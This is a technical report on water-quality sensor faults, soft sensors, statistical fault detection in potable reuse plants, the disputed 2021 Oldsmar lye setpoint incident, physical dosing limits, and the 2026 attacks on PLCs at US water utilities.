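The benefit of three instruments depends on their failing separately. If each is faulty 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the faults are independent, at least two will be faulty together less than three hours a year. If a tenth of each instrument's faults instead come from a shared cause that affects all three, the total rises to about 11 hours a year, most of it from the shared cause. Three analysers on one sample pipe all receive the wrong water when the pipe clogs. Three probes in the same tank grow the same biofilm, and if they drift together, their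 agreement makes a wrong value look trustworthy. Different measuring principles, separate sample lines and staggered cleaning all reduce the overlap. An intruder who falsifies the readings after they leave the instruments can defeat all of these measures.

When the checks reject a reading, the controller needs a fallback. A common one for chlorine is a fixed dose per cubic metre, so that the pump still follows the flow. A dose of 1.8 mg/L leaves an adequate 1.0 mg/L when the water uses up 0.8 mg/L, but only 0.4 mg/L if a storm raises that use to 1.4 mg/L. Holding the last dose before the failure can preserve an error, because a drifting analyser may already have pushed the dose to 2.1 mg/L. Manual control avoids relying on an old dose, but somebody has to be on site to test the water and adjust the pump. All these fallbacks start only after something has detected the fault, so a small bias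 may never trigger them.

### Estimated measurements

Engineers can also use a soft sensor, which estimates a quantity from related measurements. The estimate can check a real instrument or provide values where there is no instrument. Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia wanted more frequent values for organic carbon, which affects how much ozone its reuse plant needs. Salveson, Newhart and Thompson (2025), in *Machine Learning And The Future Of Water Quality Monitoring*, describe a model trained on three months of data, including 749 carbon measurements. Its typical error was 0.35 mg/L, compared with 0.71 mg/L for reusing the last measured value.

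A harder case is NDMA (N-nitrosodimethylamine), a disinfection by-product that causes cancer in animals and is small enough that some of it passes through even the finest membranes. Plants destroy it with ultraviolet light, but no commercial instrument measures it in real time, and laboratory results can take weeks or months. According to *AI Fault Detection* (Core, 2024), operators therefore set the lamps for the highest or nearly the highest concentration ever recorded and leave them at that setting.

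Researchers used 162 samples, taken over three weeks at Orange County Water District in California, to build a model that estimated NDMA with a typical error of 3 nanograms per litre. Salveson and colleagues calculate that adjusting ultraviolet lamps to such estimates would save less than 10% of the lamps' energy at Orange County and 26% at Las Virgenes, a second Californian site that would face a stricter target. Adding a safety factor for the model's error would reduce the Las Virgenes saving to 13%.

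That safety factor matters because the lamps remove a proportion of the NDMA, not a fixed amount. NAWI (2025) uses a target of 0.69 ng/L after treatment. If the model estimates 10 ng/L in the incoming water, the lamps must remove 93.1% of it. If the true value is 13 ng/L, the same setting leaves 0.90 ng/L, 30% above the target, and no online instrument will detect the excess. Average error is also not enough to judge whether a model is safe. NAWI found that several kinds of model performed alike on average, but many of them produced extreme outliers in simulated live use.

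An estimate also depends on the instruments that supply its data. NDMA at Orange County correlated strongly with the ammonia in the incoming water and the pressure drop across the membranes. An ammonia meter that drifts can therefore shift the NDMA estimate, and with it the ultraviolet dose.

### The potable reuse projects

Potable reuse means purifying treated wastewater until people can safely drink it. In indirect reuse, the purified water first spends time in an aquifer or reservoir. Direct reuse removes most of that delay, so staff have less time to find a fault before the water reaches customers.

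Carollo Engineers, Yokogawa, the National Water Research Institute and Baylor University ran a project on fault detection and process control for these plants, with funding from the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal water agency. The project's guidebook for utilities appeared in July 2026. The same four organisations and several Californian utilities took part in a sister project for NAWI. NAWI's *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Process Control for Potable Reuse with Reverse Osmosis* (2022) set out a plan to screen five methods on past data and then test the successful ones at Las Virgenes and Orange County. To pass, a method had to show potential to cut energy use by 10%, cut costs by 20% or improve reliability by 50%.

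The most detailed test of fault detection is in *Long-Term Statistical Process Monitoring of an Ultrafiltration Water Treatment Process* (Grimm, Branch and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Carollo, Baylor, the US Military Academy and the Las Virgenes utility. The utility's demonstration plant in Calabasas passes treated wastewater from the Tapia works through ultrafiltration membranes, reverse osmosis and ultraviolet treatment. The study covers the ultrafiltration membranes, which strain out particles and microbes.

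### A dirty meter and a real rise in ammonia

In April 2021 the plant had a sensor fault and a real change in its water at the same time. An interruption at Tapia stopped bacteria from converting ammonia as they normally did, so more ammonia reached the plant. The turbidity readings after the membranes then began to rise slowly because biofilm was growing inside the turbidity meter, though the same rise could have meant that particles were getting through damaged membranes. The reading returned to its usual level when staff cleaned the meter.

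Grimm and colleagues suspect that the two events had a common origin, because the upset at Tapia may also have sent nutrients downstream that fed the biofilm. If so, a rule that treats two readings changing together as a sign of a real event would have been right about the ammonia but wrong about the membranes. Results were similar on all three membrane units, which share feed water. If the meters on all three were fouling, taking the median of their readings would not have removed the drift.

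The researchers' method first predicts three monitored quantities (turbidity, ammonia and the permeability of the membrane) from other readings such as pH, temperature and flow. It subtracts each prediction from the measured value, leaving a residual that the other readings don't explain. Principal component analysis then combines the residuals into a few weighted sums, and the method calculates two statistics:

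*T*² = Σ *t*ᵢ² / λᵢ

SPE = Σ (*r*ⱼ − *r̂*ⱼ)²

Here *t*ᵢ is the current value of weighted sum *i*, and λᵢ is its variance during normal operation. The residual for monitored quantity *j* is *r*ⱼ, and *r̂*ⱼ is that residual rebuilt from the weighted sums. *T*² rises when the residuals are unusually large, and the squared prediction error (SPE) rises when they no longer fit their usual relationship. A small rise in turbidity together with a small change in permeability can therefore raise an alarm even if each reading is within its own limits.

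The adaptive lasso, a simple linear regression, worked best for the predictions. Random forests and boosted trees fit the training data so closely that their residuals were nearly zero, which made later data look abnormal whether or not anything had gone wrong. Between 16 and 19 April, *T*² exceeded its threshold for 91% of readings with the linear predictions and 39% without predictions.

The alarm did not show which quantity had caused it, or whether the cause was the water or a meter. Identifying the quantity requires another method, called fault isolation. In this case, cleaning the meter provided the evidence that it was at fault.

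### Alarms over fourteen months

Grimm and colleagues then ran the detector on records from April 2021 to May 2022, which included two weeks of known normal operation near the end and a known fault just afterwards. The method had worked on short, hand-picked periods, but with seven of the eight combinations of settings they tried on these records, it flagged at least 95% of those two weeks as abnormal on *T*².

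The failures came largely from how the detector updated itself. It relearned normal operation each time it had collected a day's worth of readings that it classified as normal. When conditions changed and it classified nearly everything as abnormal, it had too few readings to learn from and failed to adapt for months. Updating on every reading would let it learn a meter's drift as normal, as detectors on SWaT can do with a long attack.

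The best combination used a 12-day training window and a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and required five consecutive readings above a threshold. The table compares it with simple control charts that used the same settings but tracked one quantity each.

| Method | Readings flagged in the normal fortnight | Readings flagged during the known fault |
|---|---|---|
| Combined method, *T*² | 25.9% | 75.8% |
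| Combined method, SPE | 1.4% | 7.3% |
| Turbidity chart | 1.6% | 88.5% |
| Ammonia chart | 100% | 100% |
| Permeability chart | 5.2% | 1.5% |

Even at its best, *T*² was in alarm for about 92 hours of a normal fortnight, roughly 50 times the nominal rate. The researchers also chose the settings by their performance on these same two periods, so the detector might do worse on new data.

Grimm and colleagues prefer the combined method because the separate charts appear to give too many false alarms. This was true of the ammonia chart, which adapted too slowly to changing ammonia levels and was in alarm for the whole of the normal fortnight. The turbidity chart, however, performed better than *T*² on both labelled periods. It flagged 64% of readings in the year before them, against 27% for *T*², but nobody had labelled that year, so some of those alarms may have been correct. A utility that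 monitors only a few quantities could reasonably start with simple charts.

Waiting for five readings in a row delays detection by an hour, because the plant's data are 15-minute averages. That is still much quicker than the usual daily pressure test of the membranes, although that test checks them directly and doesn't depend on a turbidity meter.

Orange County uses a simpler method at its full-scale reverse osmosis plant. Intact membranes there remove more than 99.999% of pathogens. Operators monitor the membranes by comparing the concentrations of substitutes, such as calcium and organic carbon, before and after treatment. They express the removal as a logarithm, so a spike that makes the reading for purified water ten times too high lowers the result by one unit and can look like a torn membrane.

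The new method, a Shewhart sign chart, uses the last 12 hourly values to estimate how likely it is that their median has fallen below the required level, so a single extreme value counts no more than a slightly low one. NAWI reports that the chart cut alarms by more than half, compared with an alarm on every low point, and would still detect a true event within three hours. A utility can't work out from a relative figure how many alarms its staff would still have to investigate. A delay of up to three hours is also easier to accept at Orange County, where purified water goes into an aquifer, than it would be in direct reuse.

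### Deciding whether the sensor or the water has changed

If staff dismiss a real change in the readings as the effect of a dirty sensor, they may keep supplying water through a damaged membrane. If they believe a faulty sensor, they may shut down a healthy plant or, worse, cause a real problem by correcting one that doesn't exist, as the chlorine loop does when its analyser reads low. Repeated false alarms also make staff more likely to dismiss a real change. Grimm and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can make staff complacent and lead them to abandon the system.

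Suppose that 19 out of 20 high-turbidity alarms at a plant come from dirty meters. An operator who cleans the meter first will usually be right, but when the alarm is real, unsafe water will keep flowing during the cleaning. Diverting the water before inspecting the meter protects customers in every case but loses some production. Plants with little storage after treatment have the strongest reason to divert first, but they also have the most to lose from frequent interruptions.

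A detection system can help by proposing a cause with each alarm. Pecson, Pisarenko and Walker (2024), in *Integration of High-Frequency Performance Data for Microbial and Chemical Compound Control*, built one for San Diego's demonstration plant. It sorts events into failures of a monitoring point, failures of the treatment process and changes in water quality, each of which calls for a different response. The system screens the data, flags unusual values and applies rules to 22 parameters, with limits from statistical process control.

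The researchers tested the system on examples of all three kinds of event at several treatment stages, including a drifting organic-carbon meter, a frozen turbidity reading and a possible membrane breach. They report that it gave staff more warning before forced shutdowns. Such tests are useful for showing that the rules detect faults their designers anticipated, but a meter that fouls because the water has changed fits two of the categories at once.

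Sensor faults are easier to tell apart from process changes when several instruments monitor the same process. If one ozone meter's readings diverge from those of the meters upstream and downstream, that meter is probably faulty. If all the readings fall together, the water is probably consuming more ozone, or the ozone generator is producing less. The generator's power and flow readings can help distinguish these causes. A plant with only one ozone meter has to rely on a hand-held test.

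### The 2026 guidebook

Carollo Engineers (2026) announced the *AI & Machine Learning Guidebook for Potable Reuse* in July. It covers data management, model development, pilot testing, cybersecurity, staff training and long-term maintenance. A board of utilities and an independent expert panel advised on it. The guidebook recommends adopting the technology in phases. Contractor's *New AI Guidebook Helps Water Utilities Evaluate Potable Reuse Technologies* adds that utilities should validate performance and build confidence before expanding deployment.

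Each trial phase needs to last long enough to include seasonal changes, routine cleaning and some real faults. At Las Virgenes, the detector would have passed a trial of two or three weeks, but it then spent months in alarm under most of the settings tested. Staff also need to record what they find each time they investigate an alarm. Without that record, nobody can later separate the false alarms from the true ones, as happened with most of the Las Virgenes data.

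Carollo is now moving from detecting faults to controlling treatment. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection* (2026) reports that the company will lead a full-scale test with the Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts of machine learning for dosing chloramine, a disinfectant made from chlorine and ammonia. When machine learning controls the dose, a drifting sensor could change it before anyone notices the drift.

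## The 2021 Oldsmar incident and the limits on a dangerous setpoint

A water plant with accurate instruments can still overdose its water if a control loop has the wrong setpoint. The best-known example occurred in Oldsmar, a Florida city of about 15,000 people. On 5 February 2021, the sodium hydroxide setpoint at the city's water plant jumped to about 111 times its usual value, and an operator quickly changed it back. No learned model was involved. Officials have since given conflicting accounts of whether an intruder or an employee changed the setpoint, but the plant needed the same protection in either case.

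### What officials reported

ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) describes a small plant that opened in 2013 and can treat 2 million US gallons (about 7,600 cubic metres) of brackish groundwater a day by reverse osmosis. The plant adds sodium hydroxide, or lye, to make the water less acidic. Wogan's *Florida drinking water plant hack briefly raised sodium hydroxide levels 100-fold* (2021) explains that acidic or even neutral water can dissolve lead from old pipes and solder, so plants often aim for a pH of around 8.5.

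The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office gave its first account three days after the event, in *21-015 Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021). A remote user connected briefly at 8:00 a.m., which caused no concern because supervisors often did the same. At 1:30 p.m. the operator saw a remote user open the sodium hydroxide controls and raise the level. The operator immediately lowered it again. The second session lasted three to five minutes.

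That release gives no concentrations, but at a press conference the same day Sheriff Bob Gualtieri said the level had gone from about 100 parts per million (ppm) to 11,100 ppm. In water, 1 ppm is about 1 mg/L. ASCE and Connecticut Public's *FBI Called In After Hacker Tries To Poison Tampa-Area City's Water* (2021) both quote him directly. However, WUSF (2021), a local public broadcaster, gave the higher level as 11,000 ppm, ProPublica printed 1,100, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) uses both 11,100 and 11,000. The sheriff's figure has the best support, though it rests on a spoken statement rather than a published control system log.

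All these numbers describe a setpoint, and none was measured in the water. According to *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, a joint advisory by CISA, the FBI, the EPA and a fourth organisation, staff corrected the dose before the SCADA software raised an alarm, and treatment continued as normal. Gualtieri said the public was never in danger.

If the plant had dosed its water at 11,100 mg/L, the pH would have risen above 13. Experts disagreed about how that would have affected people. Patrick Coyle, who worked in the chemical industry for 20 years, told Wogan that it "would almost certainly have caused chemical burns". In the Miami Herald's *Cyberattack on Florida town's water supply shows vulnerability of infrastructure*, the water-quality researcher Katherine Alfredo expected rashes and irritated skin but probably no deaths or serious illness. The two experts may have assumed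 different amounts of dilution. The article also describes a 2007 accident in which an overdose of lye caused such skin problems in a small Massachusetts city.

### An intruder or an employee

Sheriff Gualtieri said at the press conference, "Someone hacked into the system, not just once but twice." The public evidence was the operator's account of the two sessions, and Gualtieri had no suspect.

Doubts appeared within a day. In *Considerations Regarding Oldsmar, Florida Water Treatment Plant Compromise* (2021), WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information, raised the possibility of a typing error. An authorised user might have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the last two zeros. That would produce 11,000 or 11,100, the two figures most often reported. The match suggests a typing error, but an intruder could just as easily have typed 11 in front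 of the 100.

In March 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, told a conference that there had been no attack. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reports that he called it a "non-event" that staff resolved in two minutes. Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) reports that, according to Braithwaite, FBI officials told him after a four-month investigation that their prevailing theory was that the employee who reported the change had caused it by accident while "banging on his keyboard".

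This account is second-hand, and Braithwaite did not support it with a document or respond to the newspaper's questions. He had run a city that the world's press had portrayed as careless, which gave him a reason to welcome the theory. His wording also varied, and in a remark quoted by the television station WTSP, he said the employee "was assumed to have caused it", which is weaker than a finding. An accidental keystroke also does not explain why the operator reported watching a remote user for several minutes. But if the operator made the mistake, that report needs confirmation from the plant's records.

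The FBI's statement is narrower than Braithwaite's summary of it. According to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, Braithwaite said the FBI had found "no evidence of any access from the outside". The bureau said in April 2023 that it had not been able to confirm that "a targeted cyber intrusion" started the incident. This doesn't rule out an intrusion, particularly an untargeted one, and it doesn't mention an employee. The FBI would not tell the Tampa Bay Times when it had finished investigating or whether it had shared its results with the city.

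The opening of CISA's advisory still attributes the change to "unidentified cyber actors", but a few lines later the advisory now includes the FBI's statement that it could not confirm an intrusion. A February 2021 copy of the summary lacks that statement. The sheriff's case was still open in April 2023.

An employee's error now looks at least as likely as an attack, but the public record does not establish who changed the setpoint, whether the change was deliberate, or whether anyone outside the city connected to the plant that day. Politicians still cite the case with more confidence than this record supports. Scott Franklin told a US House hearing in 2026 that a "cyber-lapse" had briefly raised sodium hydroxide in the water supply to deadly levels (*Opening Statement of Chairman Scott Franklin*). "Cyber-lapse" fits either explanation, but nobody has shown that the concentration in the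 water supply changed.

### Safeguards that existed and safeguards that officials described

Officials said other safeguards would have protected customers if the operator had missed the change. The table separates what they said from what the public evidence supports.

| Safeguard | What officials said | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Noticed the change and reversed it at once | Both accounts of the cause agree that an employee reversed it |
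| pH alarms | Would have alerted staff throughout the system | No alarm sounded before the correction; no published settings or test results |
| Travel time | 24 to 36 hours before the water reached the supply system | Plausible for a plant with storage; no published calculation |
| Testing before release | Further checks on water quality were in place | No published description of the tests or how often staff did them |
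| Pump capacity | No figure given | Unknown |

Only the operator's correction actually happened. The pH alarms probably existed, since Braithwaite described them in some detail, but they may have had the wrong limits or a fouled probe. The city declined to answer questions from ASCE and ProPublica. In ProPublica's article, Mark Montgomery, who directed a federal commission on cyber defence, doubted that the alarms would have helped against a capable intruder, who might have altered them as well. His objection applies much less to a typing error, which would not normally change the alarms.

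Accounts differ on where the water would have been after a day. In FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*, Gualtieri says it would have taken 24 to 36 hours to "hit the water supply system", while ProPublica says it would have taken at least 24 hours to reach kitchen taps. At full production, a 24-hour delay implies about 7,600 cubic metres of water between the dosing point and the end point. Some water passes through a tank faster than average, so the first caustic water could arrive early. The delay is useful only if somebody discovers the problem during it, so the sheriff's assurance that the plant checked water before release, relayed in CWEA's *Florida Hacking an Important Reminder About Cybersecurity Training* (2021), matters more than the number of hours.

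The equipment may have made the full dose impossible. At the plant's full flow, a dose of 100 mg/L requires about 0.76 tonnes of sodium hydroxide a day, and 11,100 mg/L requires 84 tonnes. At the higher dose, a normal month's supply would last about six and a half hours. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's *Attack against Florida Water Treatment Facility* (2021), who claimed experience in the industry, wrote that they had never seen a water plant whose pumps could inject a hundred times the normal amount. The comment is weak evidence about Oldsmar, but the quantities required make it believable.

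### Limits outside the controller

In Scientific American's *How Hackers Tried to Add Dangerous Lye into a City's Water Supply*, Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity professor at Georgetown University, points out that safe equipment does not endanger people, no matter who gives the instruction. By that standard, a setpoint of 11,100 ppm should get the same response whether an intruder chose it, an employee mistyped it or a learned controller calculated it from water unlike anything in its training data.

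A learned controller would, however, weaken the one safeguard that worked at Oldsmar, which was an operator noticing the change. The operator ignored the morning's remote session because such sessions were routine. If a model changes the setpoint every few minutes, as K-water's dosing system can, those changes become routine too, and an operator has less reason to check any one of them. Correcting the setpoint may not be enough. Unlike an employee who mistypes a setpoint once, a model with the same inputs will calculate the same bad dose in the next cycle, so the operator also has to switch the model off.

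The simplest limit is a maximum on the value that staff can enter. Oldsmar's screen evidently accepted 11,100, if the reported figure is right. Idaho National Laboratory says staff could choose from a wide range because the groundwater varied, but the sheriff's release it cites does not include that explanation. An entry limit on the screen also does not constrain a model that sends its setpoints straight to the PLC. The PLC itself has to apply the limit to every setpoint from any source, and the model must not be able to change that limit.

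Limits in software can fail along with the software. CISA's advisory therefore recommends independent systems that physically prevent dangerous conditions. Its examples are the size of the chemical pump, the size of the chemical reservoir, gearing on valves and pressure switches. A small utility can work out the worst its equipment could do without predicting how the control system might fail. Some pumps also allow staff to set a physical limit by hand. H2M's *Sodium Hydroxide Treatment System* (2023), a specification for a village in New York State, calls for lye pumps with a manual stroke-length control, separate from the speed control. If staff set the stroke to 40%, a command for full speed delivers only about 40% of the pump's capacity.

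Suppose a plant treats 300 cubic metres of water an hour and normally adds 100 mg/L of sodium hydroxide, or 30 kg an hour. Its pump can deliver at most 60 kg an hour. A setpoint of 11,100 mg/L would require 3,330 kg an hour, so the water would receive only 200 mg/L. The pump's limit greatly reduces the possible harm, but the dose is still double the normal one. If the flow then falls to 75 cubic metres an hour while the pump stays at full speed, the dose rises to 800 mg/L. The pump's size limits the kilograms delivered per hour, not the concentration, so the plant also needs a trip that slows or stops the pump when the flow drops.

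A physical maximum does not protect against too small a dose, because a pump of any size can stop running. This matters less for lye, where the immediate danger is an overdose, than for chlorine, where a dose of zero leaves pathogens alive.

### A wrong dose inside the permitted range

Hard limits do much less against an error of ordinary size. Suppose the plant's raw water varies, so engineers let the PLC accept any dose from 50 to 150 mg/L. Today's water contains about 110 mg/L of dissolved carbon dioxide and little else that resists a change in pH. Textbook chemistry then gives roughly these results:

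| Dose (mg/L) | pH of the treated water |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6.4 |
| 90 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 8.3 |
| 110 | 9.4 |
| 150 | 10.2 |
| 11,100 (outside the range) | above 13 |

The range prevents a catastrophic dose but still allows a pH anywhere from 6.4 to 10.2. A dosing error of 10 mg/L in either direction changes the pH by about one unit. If WaterISAC's guess about the typing error is right, the Oldsmar employee meant to enter 110 or 111. No one would have reported that setpoint to the police, even if it had been wrong for that day's water.

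An alarm on a separate pH meter, set to sound above 9, would catch the dose of 110 mg/L. The dose of 90 mg/L is harder to catch because a pH of 7.3 looks normal and causes no immediate complaints. If a model held that dose for months, perhaps because it had learned from a biased instrument, it would appear to be saving 10% of the chemical, but the water could slowly dissolve lead from customers' pipes.

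Engineers can narrow the range of allowed doses, but too narrow a range will block the correct dose when the groundwater changes. They can also adjust the range to the raw water, for example by keeping the model within 5% of a dose that a simple formula calculates from measurements of that water. This range can be wrong when the measurements are, whereas a fixed maximum or a small pump does not depend on them. A plant could reasonably use both kinds of limit, with the adjustable range inside the fixed one. It would still need regular laboratory tests of pH and lead sampling at customers' taps, since an error of a few milligrams per litre could stay within every limit at the plant.

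## The 2026 attacks on controllers at US water systems

It is unclear whether anyone attacked Oldsmar's plant, but hackers did disrupt PLCs at US water systems in 2026. The largest known wave, on 26 and 27 July, affected more than 30 systems in Minnesota and others from New Jersey to Michigan. Several utilities could no longer monitor or control equipment and had to run it by hand. Customers still had water in most of the cases officials have described.

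### Aliquippa and the advisory of April 2026

A similar campaign began in November 2023, when CyberAv3ngers disrupted PLCs and operators' screens in several US industries. US agencies say the group is affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The campaign's best-known victim was the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where the hackers reached a device at a booster pumping station (Levy 2024, *If you told me to list 10 things that would go wrong*). They made equipment there display anti-Israel messages (McLaughlin 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The attack caused no major disruption, but the wider campaign compromised at least 75 devices.

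The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and attacks on American PLCs resumed by March at the latest. On 7 April, the FBI, CISA and other agencies issued the first joint federal warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The agencies said an Iranian-affiliated group had disrupted PLCs in local government, water and energy. EPA (2026) added that victims had reported wiped configurations, sensor tampering and disrupted operator screens.

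On 22 July the agencies updated the advisory to report that attackers had disabled critical shutdowns and alarms at some sites, so a process could become unsafe without operators knowing. The agencies did not identify these sites, which may not have been waterworks. The attacks in Minnesota began four days after the update.

### The attacks of 26 and 27 July

Early on Monday 27 July, an operator in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, noticed that the water tower needed refilling but the well was not running. Attackers had shut down the controls for the well and treatment plant, according to the city's statement in MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). The city asked residents to use less water while the tower supplied them, and withdrew the request later that day.

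The city announced the outage at about 9:30 a.m. on 27 July, while crews were still looking for the cause, so the date of 13 July given in WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* is wrong. The article also reports that the outage lasted nearly two hours. Mayor Nate George said that staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). If George counted from when staff began work, the plant could well have been offline for two hours.

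The other communities that have described their incidents fared better, except for Clayton County, near Atlanta. The table draws on local reporting and on statements from cities and utilities, including the City of Maple Plain (2026). WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* covers Clayton County, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cape May, Woodbine water systems targeted in cyberattack. Here’s what we know* (2026) covers New Jersey.

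| Place | What stopped working | Effect on customers | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Controls of the well and treatment plant | Request to use less water for a few hours | Supplied the town from the tower, restored a backup and restarted the plant |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations | None | Sent staff to check each site |
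| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Some automated controls | None | Ran the system manually |
| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Some automated controls | None | Used contingency procedures under a local emergency, which ended on 29 July |
| Clayton County, Georgia | A pump station | Low pressure or no water in some areas for about three hours; boil-water advisory | Sent crews to the station, who restored pressure |
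| Cape May and Woodbine, New Jersey | Remote monitoring and control, with both systems affected for about 12 hours | None | Ran the systems manually |

Clayton County had the clearest loss of supply, but the link to an attack is tentative. A week after the pump station failed, the county's water authority said that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to the disruption". WSB-TV reported at the time that the authority had to issue the boil-water advisory because the pressure had dropped. The authority lifted the advisory on 28 July, after tests showed that the water was safe.

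Reports about boil-water notices seem to conflict mainly because they cover different places and times. Minnesota's IT agency said on 28 July that it knew of no active request for residents to change how they used drinking water. Two days later, in a statement about the whole country, CISA (2026) said that attacks on water-sector PLCs had led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation.

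Also on 30 July, the FBI and EPA issued *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. Some had lost pressure, and some had flooding. The alert doesn't give locations, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how severe the flooding was or how long it lasted.

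### How many systems and how many states

On 21 August CISA published guidance that included the first national count, according to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026). The agency had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July. Several headlines, including SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), wrongly described these as 100 utilities. Most of the affected systems were PLCs, and one utility can have many, so CISA's figure isn't comparable with Minnesota's count of community water systems. It also covers only the activity that CISA observed.

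SecureWorld reports that attackers had targeted systems in at least 12 states, including South Dakota and Alabama. That figure may not come from CISA, because SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* attributes it to earlier reports. The firmest official minimum is seven states. *Oregon drinking water system accessed in recent cyber attacks* (Sherwood, 2026) reports that the Oregon governor's office confirmed on 7 August that hackers had reached a water district's operational technology, but officials would not say whether the case was connected to the other attacks.

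None of these counts measures how many places had trouble with their water. In Minnesota, "impacted" meant that investigators had confirmed malicious activity in a system's technology, as Stengle and Tucker (2026) explain in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*. Michigan reported nine affected systems, all operating safely, according to Fortune (2026). CISA said no attack had caused significant disruption, although residents of Clayton County had no water for three hours. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin he could not recall so many simultaneous targets "with operational impact".

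### Suspicion of Iran

The April advisory attributes the earlier campaign to an Iranian-affiliated group, but the FBI and EPA named no culprit in their alert about the late July attacks. Minnesota's IT agency told The Hacker News (2026) that the July incidents had similar timing and targets, but investigators could not yet say whether a single actor was behind them all.

US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definitive conclusion, according to unnamed officials cited in *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The same article reports that Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, blamed Iran, while President Trump dismissed that idea and blamed Minnesota's own officials. By 12 August the federal government had not officially named anyone, and neither Iran nor the known Iranian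 hacker groups had claimed responsibility, according to McLaughlin.

A utility needs much the same defences whoever the attackers were, but their aims affect how much reassurance it can take from the light damage. Alex Orleans, a threat analyst at Sublime Security, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran generally seeks psychological effects more than outright destruction. If Iran was responsible and Orleans is right, the damage was light partly because the attackers did not try to cause more.

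### AI-generated scripts and later news

NSA (2026) and other agencies warned on 19 August that hackers were using AI-generated scripts to study PLCs in the United States and develop ways to attack them. The hackers had targeted six sectors, including water and wastewater treatment. NSA's announcement does not name any utility breached with such a script.

*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) connects the scripts with the attacks on water systems because both involve PLCs. The connection is weak, because NSA's warning concerns one manufacturer's controllers and the FBI said on 30 July that it had seen the late-July activity only on another manufacturer's. Sabin's broader point is better supported. Experts said that AI reduces the time and skill hackers need to understand specialised equipment, which used to require obtaining the device or studying its manuals.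 Obscure equipment therefore protects a small utility less than it used to.

Defenders are also trying AI. McLaughlin reports that a project with Vanderbilt University, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, is training AI agents to protect water utilities' operational technology in real time. An agent with authority to act would need the same scrutiny as a learned controller, because if it isolated a healthy PLC after a false alarm, operators would lose monitoring and control, as they did in the July attacks.

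*FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (Newsradio 95 WXTK, 23 November 2026) describes seven affected states, pressure loss and flooding. These details match the FBI and EPA's alert of 30 July, so news reports in late November do not necessarily mean a new wave of attacks.

### Stored water and manual operation

Braham's tower gave staff time to find the fault and restart the plant. That time depends on how full a tower is and how much water people use. Suppose a town of 1,700 uses 300 litres per person a day, or about 21 cubic metres an hour. A tower holding 200 cubic metres would last more than nine hours at that rate, but less than five if the failure came when morning demand was twice the average. A fire could empty it sooner. Asking residents to save water, as Braham did, extends the time.

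Stored water helps only if it can reach customers. Some people in Clayton County lost supply within hours after one pump station failed. The authority hasn't explained why, but in many networks water cannot reach higher ground without a working pump, however much is stored elsewhere.

The FBI and EPA found that the attacks' effect on each utility depended partly on whether the PLC only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and on whether staff could switch to manual control. The water authority in Coweta County, Georgia, switched to manual control after losing contact with its PLCs, shutting down its automated system as a precaution, WSB-TV reports. The public works director of Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, told MPR News that the city had planned for such events and put extra staff on monitoring the system.

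That takes staff, and many small towns have very few. Braham disconnected its plant from the internet after the attack, and by early August its two public works employees had to be inside the building to change anything, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Two people working 40 hours each can cover at most 80 of the week's 168 hours. The town can manage this for a while if its water changes slowly, but it would be much harder at a river plant in storm season.

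Staff also switch to manual operation only when they know it is needed. The late-July attacks were fairly easy to notice because wells stopped and screens lost contact with equipment. The July update describes a worse situation, in which displays look normal while alarms and shutdowns no longer work. "No alerts fire and the process can enter an unsafe condition," Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Staff who regularly took water samples by hand might still notice, but a control-room operator who relied on the screen would have no reason to take over.

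The public record may also make the fallbacks look more reliable than they were. WNOV (2026) reported that only four of Minnesota's 30 or more affected systems had been named publicly by 29 July. Cities that kept their service running had the most reason to issue reassuring statements, and the utilities that reported flooding to the FBI remain anonymous.

### What the attacks mean for learned controllers

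The federal alerts and the cities' statements describe attacks on conventional controllers, and none mentions a learned one. Few US utilities were using learned controllers in 2023, and investigators have published little about the equipment at most of the affected sites, so the lack of reports isn't evidence that learned controllers resist attack. The attacks are still relevant because a learned controller usually receives readings and sends commands through PLCs.

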